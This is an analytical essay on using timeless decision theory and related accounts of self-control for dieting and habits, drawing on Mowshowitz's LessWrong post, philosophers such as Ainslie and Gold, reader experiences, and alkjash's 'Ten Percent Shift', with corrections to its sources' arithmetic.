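The best defence of TDT came in reply to the comment about strategies. If a person discounts hyperbolically, their selves at different times have different preferences, and the earlier self can't force the later one to do anything. The selves are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, much as Ainslie holds.

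This reply does identify the pull of making an exception, which the talk of strategies leaves out, but it covers only two selves. The dilemma in the worked example needs many later selves, because abstaining on any single later day is worth at most about 1.1 points to today's self, while the snack is worth 6. A dilemma also doesn't show by itself that TDT is the solution, since a causal theorist has a reason to cooperate too if later selves will react to what you do today. The claim that CDT gives the same advice is right when that reaction is strong enough, but wrong in the case of the memory drug.

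The comment about imagination fits the moment outside the pizza place well, since Mowshowitz's question removed the delay from the comparison. But the comment doesn't explain why remembering that he would decide the same way next time helped him at meals.

Another reader, citing Ainslie, suggested that thinking in terms of TDT might itself provide the evidence of future self-control that makes abstaining worthwhile. This seems the most plausible account of how the theory could help a dieter. If you are convinced that today's choice stands for all the others, a lapse will lower your confidence more and a success will raise it more, which widens the gap between *p* and *q*. The conviction has this effect whether or not TDT is correct. Mowshowitz counted full belief in what he was doing among his advantages.

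### Reasoning as a team

The philosopher Natalie Gold offers a way to abstain that doesn't depend on the gap. Her example in *Guard against temptation* (2021) is a person who would like one biscuit with her coffee. Beforehand she prefers one biscuit to none, and none to two. Once she has eaten one, she prefers two to one, and one to none. If she foresees this change and reasons in the standard way, she won't eat any, although she prefers one biscuit to none at every stage.

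Gold's solution borrows from theories of teamwork. A team member asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of actions is best for the team, and does their own part. A tempted person can likewise ask what they should do as a person who exists over time, and do today's part of the best plan. An intention is then a plan that an earlier self made and stored in memory for later selves to follow.

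In the worked example, a person who gives every day equal weight compares 40 with 10 each time. Abstaining is today's part of the plan whatever happens on the other days, so today's choice doesn't have to influence anything. This is close to Mowshowitz's question about having the slimmer body that same day. Other goals depend more on whether later selves cooperate. If fitting into a dress requires skipping a certain number of desserts, skipping one is useless unless you skip enough of the others, so Gold's reasoner considers how likely later selves are to do their part. The best plan may also include occasional lapses.

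It's hard to say why the self at the counter should think as a team member at all. Gold admits that asking what best serves your goals can't settle this, because the self at the counter and the whole person have different goals. And if you should look beyond the present moment, why not consider everyone else too? Gold looks for an answer in people's need to pursue lasting projects, such as staying healthy.

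Some suggestive evidence comes from psychology. Bartels and Urminsky found that making people feel less connected to their future selves made them less patient. But as Gold notes, they may simply have cared less about those selves, without any change in whom they were reasoning for.

### Keeping faith with an earlier decision

A recent proposal reinterprets FDT and its relatives as a theory of commitment. Its author grants that following them can look irrational at the moment of choice, and suggests that you now make one general commitment to do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do. You then keep it out of loyalty to your past self, much as you might get up early because you told yourself to the night before. A dieter would walk past the pizza place because of the resolution they made that morning, rather than because of how doing so would affect next week.

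In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun similarly argues that a resolution gives you an extra reason to act, as a promise does. A common objection is that you could then make any foolish act reasonable just by resolving to do it.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma doubts that you owe your past self anything. If that self is like another person, she made the plan without consulting you, like a neighbour who harvests your field while you nap and then expects you to return the favour. If she is you, then you have changed your mind, and people who change their minds are normally free to revise their plans. Gold replies that only the self at the counter has changed its mind, while the person over time has kept the same judgement.

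Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, relies on regret instead. You have a policy of one glass of wine at dinner, but halfway through the meal you would rather have a second. Normally your present judgement should override an old policy. But if you know you will regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it, that knowledge can undermine your present judgement, so the policy still applies.

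Holton tests this condition on Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows lasting commitment to whichever he is with. Sticking with one of them would be rational, but he may be contented enough to regret neither choice or gloomy enough to regret both. Most dieters' regrets are easier to predict, and Mowshowitz could be fairly sure how he would feel about the knots afterwards.

It is also unclear what makes you keep a commitment when nothing outside you enforces it. Ainslie imagines an actor who has to look terrified before a toboggan run. A stuntman can do the run, but the actor can't fake the fear, so he has to really intend to go down. He can't intend to if he expects to back out after the scene. Ainslie argues that the actor can stake only his ability to believe his own intentions the next time he faces something frightening. If that is right, loyalty to a past resolution still depends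 on what breaking it would do to later ones.

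## How readers used, criticised and adapted the method

In April 2026, Mowshowitz's post had the highest score of the 31 posts listed on LessWrong's page about Yudkowsky's TDT. It had 147 points, and a general FAQ on decision theory came second with 120. Yudkowsky's highest-scoring post on the list had 64, and the sketch that Mowshowitz had read scored 54. The diet post had 242 comments, and only two posts on the list had more.

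People were apparently still finding the diet post long after 2011. In May 2024, a list of links under *Applied Picoeconomics*, a LessWrong post about keeping oaths to oneself, showed the diet post at 127 points. Two years later it had 147. These scores don't equal the number of voters, because votes from established members carry more weight. One reader guessed that the title alone had brought in at least half of the upvotes.

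One reader who had started Yudkowsky's paper on TDT concluded that the theory might be useful for AI research, but saw no reason to learn it personally. Another reader answered with a link to Mowshowitz's post. When a sceptic asked whether anyone had tested FDT in the real world, somebody cited the weight loss. The sceptic objected that there are millions of stories about losing weight thanks to one thing or another, and a third person replied that a weak data point is still a data point. That's fair, although Mowshowitz lost the weight before he had heard of TDT.

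The post has a cult following in the sense that people on LessWrong bring it up when somebody asks what TDT is good for in ordinary life. When another user was trying to recall a post about TDT, jam_brand guessed that it was this one. But all of this evidence comes from a single community with an unusual interest in decision theory, so it doesn't show whether the post reached anyone outside that community, or whether the people who voted for it changed how they ate.

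Some readers teased the post affectionately. One looked forward to a magazine cover calling TDT the hottest new way to get washboard abs, and another said the post had mainly made them crave garlic knots. A more pointed joke was that Mowshowitz had just needed something to convince himself with, and could have used quantum mechanics or evolutionary biology instead. Someone replied that TDT is at least supposed to be a method of choosing how to act.

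### Flossing and donuts

The clearest success in the comments involved flossing. One reader was tired every night after dinner and wanted to skip it. They started telling themselves that whatever they did that night, they would probably do every night, and to their surprise it "worked like a charm". They thought flossing suited the method especially well because the situation is almost identical every evening.

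Another reader faced a pile of donuts in the office cafeteria every morning. They worked out what a daily donut would do over a year of 250 working days, at 180 calories each and 3,500 calories to a pound of body weight:

250 × 180 / 3,500 ≈ 13 pounds.

They then treated the 13 pounds as an immediate gain and compared it with their goal of weighing 10 pounds less in a year.

The 3,500-calorie rule is a poor guide over a period this long. A heavier body burns more energy, so eating the same extra calories each day adds less and less weight until the weight levels off. The metabolism researcher Kevin Hall and his colleagues proposed a better rule of thumb in 2011: every extra 10 calories a day eventually adds about a pound, with roughly half of the gain in the first year. Averaged over the year, the donuts come to about 123 calories a day. Under Hall's rule, they would add about 6 pounds in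 the first year and about 12 in the end, whereas the old rule predicts a gain of 13 pounds every year.

The sum also left out later eating, which would raise the total. The reader kept track and found that on days that began with a donut, they ate an extra 200 to 300 calories later. If so, each donut added more than twice its own calories to their intake.

This reader denied that skipping today's donut decided anything about tomorrow's. They would reason afresh each morning, and if their circumstances had changed they might choose differently, with "no guilt, no fuss". They used the yearly total only to measure the stakes. By the 3,500-calorie rule, a single donut adds about a twentieth of a pound, too little to notice on a bathroom scale. Multiplying both the pleasure and the weight by 250 makes the weight large enough to think about without changing which matters more. A dieter can use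 the method this way without believing that their choices are linked.

At first the reader had to go through the reasoning several times a day. Later, on many days, they didn't even notice the donuts. They had also learned that they couldn't eat donuts just occasionally, because eating them on a few mornings set off cravings that lasted for days.

The same comparison can favour eating. One reader had stopped worrying about her weight when she realised that she preferred her present life to a thin one without cheesecake and fried food. By making the trade-off explicit, she also saw that she had been pointlessly limiting fruit and legumes, out of a vague idea that they displaced vegetables, long after she had given up trying to limit chocolate. Another reader, who had gone from 220 pounds to about 190 while still eating cheesecake every two weeks, questioned whether the choice was so stark.

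One person who had already thought along these lines reported that TDT hadn't cured their akrasia, the habit of acting against one's own better judgement. Another had lost 120 pounds using only the rule of thumb that the lasting happiness of not being fat outweighs the brief happiness of eating pizza. Reports like these show that some people found the idea useful, but they aren't enough to estimate a success rate, because people who tried the method and gave up had little reason to come back and comment.

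### Bodies that respond differently

Yudkowsky objected to the diet rather than the decision theory. He wrote in the comments that people who are not "metabolically privileged" can't lose weight just by eating less, because their fat cells hold on to their fat. He said they end up lying down, very cold and hardly able to move. He had not tried to starve himself to that extent, but he had recently watched it happen to somebody else. He referred readers to his essay warning people not to assume that what works for them will work for others, which Mowshowitz had already linked to in a disclaimer at the top of his post.

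A long argument about thermodynamics followed. The most sensible reply was that energy has to balance, but that it can do so in more than one way. A body that takes in less energy can burn its fat, or it can slow down and use less energy.

A later first-person account, evidently Yudkowsky's, in the answers to the LessWrong post *Genuine question if Eliezer is so rational why is he fat*, changes the objection. He now says he does lose weight if he spends one month in three on about 700 calories a day, an intake that is risky without medical supervision. In the other two months he eats enough to work, still goes to bed hungry, and gains one or two pounds a week. If he eats less than that, his hands tremble and his mind fogs. He lists many diets, exercise programmes and drugs that failed to solve this, including thyroid medication, which would answer a commenter who in 2011 had suggested a thyroid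 problem.

Yudkowsky's account, like Mowshowitz's, is one man's report on his own body. If it is accurate, the question outside the pizza place leaves out the possibility that dieting will make someone unable to work for months. Mowshowitz didn't have to include this because his circumstances let him put up with some hunger. A person with Yudkowsky's metabolism could judge the whole series of choices correctly, have enough willpower to stick to the diet, and still reasonably decide against it.

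### Keeping the weight off

Another commenter considered losing weight the easy part. They wrote that keeping it off for five years or more would be truly impressive, and asked how long Mowshowitz had done so. By then he had kept the weight off for more than five years and had relaxed some of the rules.

That makes him very unusual. In 2018 Hall and the physician Scott Kahan reviewed the research on maintaining weight loss, including a pooled analysis of 29 long-term studies. On average, people had regained more than half of the lost weight within two years and more than 80% within five. Mowshowitz's statement that diets like his never work, to a first approximation, therefore only slightly exaggerates how often they fail.

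Hall and Kahan also explain why the later years are hard. For each kilogram a person loses, they burn about 20 to 30 fewer calories a day, while their appetite rises by about 100 calories a day. This is a problem for anyone who expects to always choose the same way in the same situation. A dieter who has lost 10 kilograms is hungrier at the same meal than when they made the rule, so their earlier success at keeping it came under easier conditions.

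### "TDT for Humans"

One reader doubted the donut calculation's assumption that eating a donut now meant eating one every day, and that refusing one meant always refusing. They said they couldn't predict what they would want later, and refusing might just make them eat twice as much in the afternoon. Others suggested keeping records, because people are often more predictable than they realise. Someone else suspected that people with stable moods would find the method easier.

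In 2018 a LessWrong writer called alkjash revised the method to address this kind of doubt. *TDT for Humans* is the nineteenth part of Hammertime, a 30-part series on self-improvement, and lists Mowshowitz's post as background reading. It starts with a strong version of Mowshowitz's idea, in which you make each decision as if you would immediately collect the long-term rewards of making it every time. alkjash tells readers who have never lived this way to stop and try it for a week, then explains why taking the idea literally requires too much self-deception.

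One obstacle is that a person has competing motives, which alkjash calls spirits. Each serves a basic need such as hunger, friendship or curiosity, and only one or two are in charge at any time. They differ in what they value and even in what they remember. After watching a whole season of *Game of Thrones* on a 13-hour flight, alkjash was in an unusually nasty mood the next day, and thought that more comedies on the plane might have prevented it. If such accidents determine which motive is in charge, a resolution made in one mood may have little effect on a choice made in another.

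Another obstacle is that you have to judge which situations count as similar. You are supposed to decide the same way in all of them, but you will be tempted to draw the boundary so that today falls outside it. The post calls this conceptual gerrymandering. Ainslie's recovering alcoholic has the same trouble with New Year's Eve. Stating the boundary clearly helps, but alkjash doesn't think it solves the problem, because life has too many variables to list and people keep changing what they pay attention to. For example, reading a good article can make two situations that used to look alike seem different.

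Acting a certain way strengthens the habit and can also change your values or your idea of who you are. Repeatedly doing something you are averse to wears away the aversion, much as exposure therapy reduces a fear, but this happens to useful aversions as well as harmful ones. A commenter added that a bad enough experience can instead make you less willing to try again.

This last obstacle weakens the case for applying TDT, since a dieter won't make quite the same calculation tomorrow as today. But it also gives the dieter an ordinary causal reason to abstain.

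In the comments, one reader preferred to say that you already will make the same decision in all similar situations, so the extra fry you eat now stands for all the extra fries you will ever eat. alkjash replied that the present situation is special because you are thinking about it. Even people on a diet make a conscious decision only a small fraction of the times they eat. Today's careful choice may be good evidence about your other careful choices but weak evidence about the handfuls of crisps you eat while watching television. Mowshowitz's ban on all snacks seems well designed for this problem because he didn't have to weigh up each handful, though he still had to notice that he was about to eat one.

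### The Ten Percent Shift

In place of the strong version, alkjash offers the Ten Percent Shift, in which you assume that a choice gets 10% easier each time you make it. If dragging yourself to the gym takes 100 units of willpower on the first visit, it takes 90 on the second, 80 on the third and so on, until the eleventh takes none. The post gives the total as 500 units, but the ten amounts add up to 550.

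The "10%" here is a tenth of the original effort. If each visit instead took 10% less effort than the one before, the first ten would take about 651 units in total, the eleventh would still take about 35, and the habit would never become completely effortless.

The Shift then becomes a rule to act as if each decision earns you a tenth of the value of making it indefinitely. You count a single decision as losing you 10 pounds instead of 100, and you have to make ten in a row to get the full reward. According to alkjash, the exact number doesn't matter.

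But it can matter a lot. In the earlier worked example, today's snack beat abstaining by 6 points. If a tenth of the value of the later days depends on today's choice, abstaining gains only about 2.3 points over a month, but about 8.8 over a year, which is enough to outweigh the snack. One reader liked the model but thought a "one-percent shift" would describe them better, because new habits took them a very long time to feel natural. At one percent, abstaining gains only about 2 points even over fifty years, so this person would eat the snack.

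The Shift does deal with some of the obstacles. Someone who has made the same choice ten times has probably made it in several moods, so more of their competing motives have gone along with it. The commitment is also supposed to unambiguously cover every situation that lies between those ten. That is too optimistic, because if life has as many variables as alkjash says, almost any new situation will differ from all ten in some respect. For example, someone who went to the gym ten times in a quiet month may still not go in the first week with a new baby.

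Habits also don't reliably continue without willpower. One reader did yoga every day until it got easy, then became bored and stopped. The same reader did find that going more than a day or two without exercise now took willpower, so the model fits some habits well. But Mowshowitz still found the original diet a daily effort more than 20 years later, which the model doesn't explain well.

### When one lapse seems to settle everything

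The most serious warning in the comments on *TDT for Humans* concerned people who already judge themselves harshly. A commenter wrote that if every action shows what kind of person you are, even small decisions can become agonising. You miss one trip to the gym and conclude that you are someone who doesn't go. Because many people attach moral importance to exercise, you may then conclude that you are a bad or useless person. The shame makes it harder to go next time, which seems to confirm what you concluded about yourself.

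The commenter thought many people in this position first need to learn the opposite of TDT, that missing the gym once is only missing it once. They compared this to unlearning the all-or-nothing thinking that is often part of depression. The abstinence violation effect suggests that people who treat one lapse as a total failure can end up giving up altogether.

Their remedy was to stop making claims "that are stronger than reality". Making a decision today makes you more likely to make the same one in similar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that you will every time. Putting it this way is also less fatalistic.

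This wording is more accurate, and the earlier arithmetic shows that a moderate increase in likelihood can justify abstaining. But it may motivate people less, since part of the method's force seems to come from believing that everything depends on the present choice. That belief also makes a lapse more discouraging, so the strong wording suits someone who rarely slips, while someone who slips often is probably better off with the mild one.

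A dieter can also write the rule so that there are fewer ways to break it. *Applied Picoeconomics*, which Mowshowitz lists among the alternatives to his approach, takes its name from Ainslie's term for his own theory. It advises swearing only oaths that you can keep, since breaking one makes the next harder to keep. Its author could never have kept an oath to study for six hours a day. It also recommends that an oath concern something measurable, such as time spent, because a promise to "eat better" is useless, and that it include "release valves". Mowshowitz's release valves were the treats he allowed himself after a good weigh-in.
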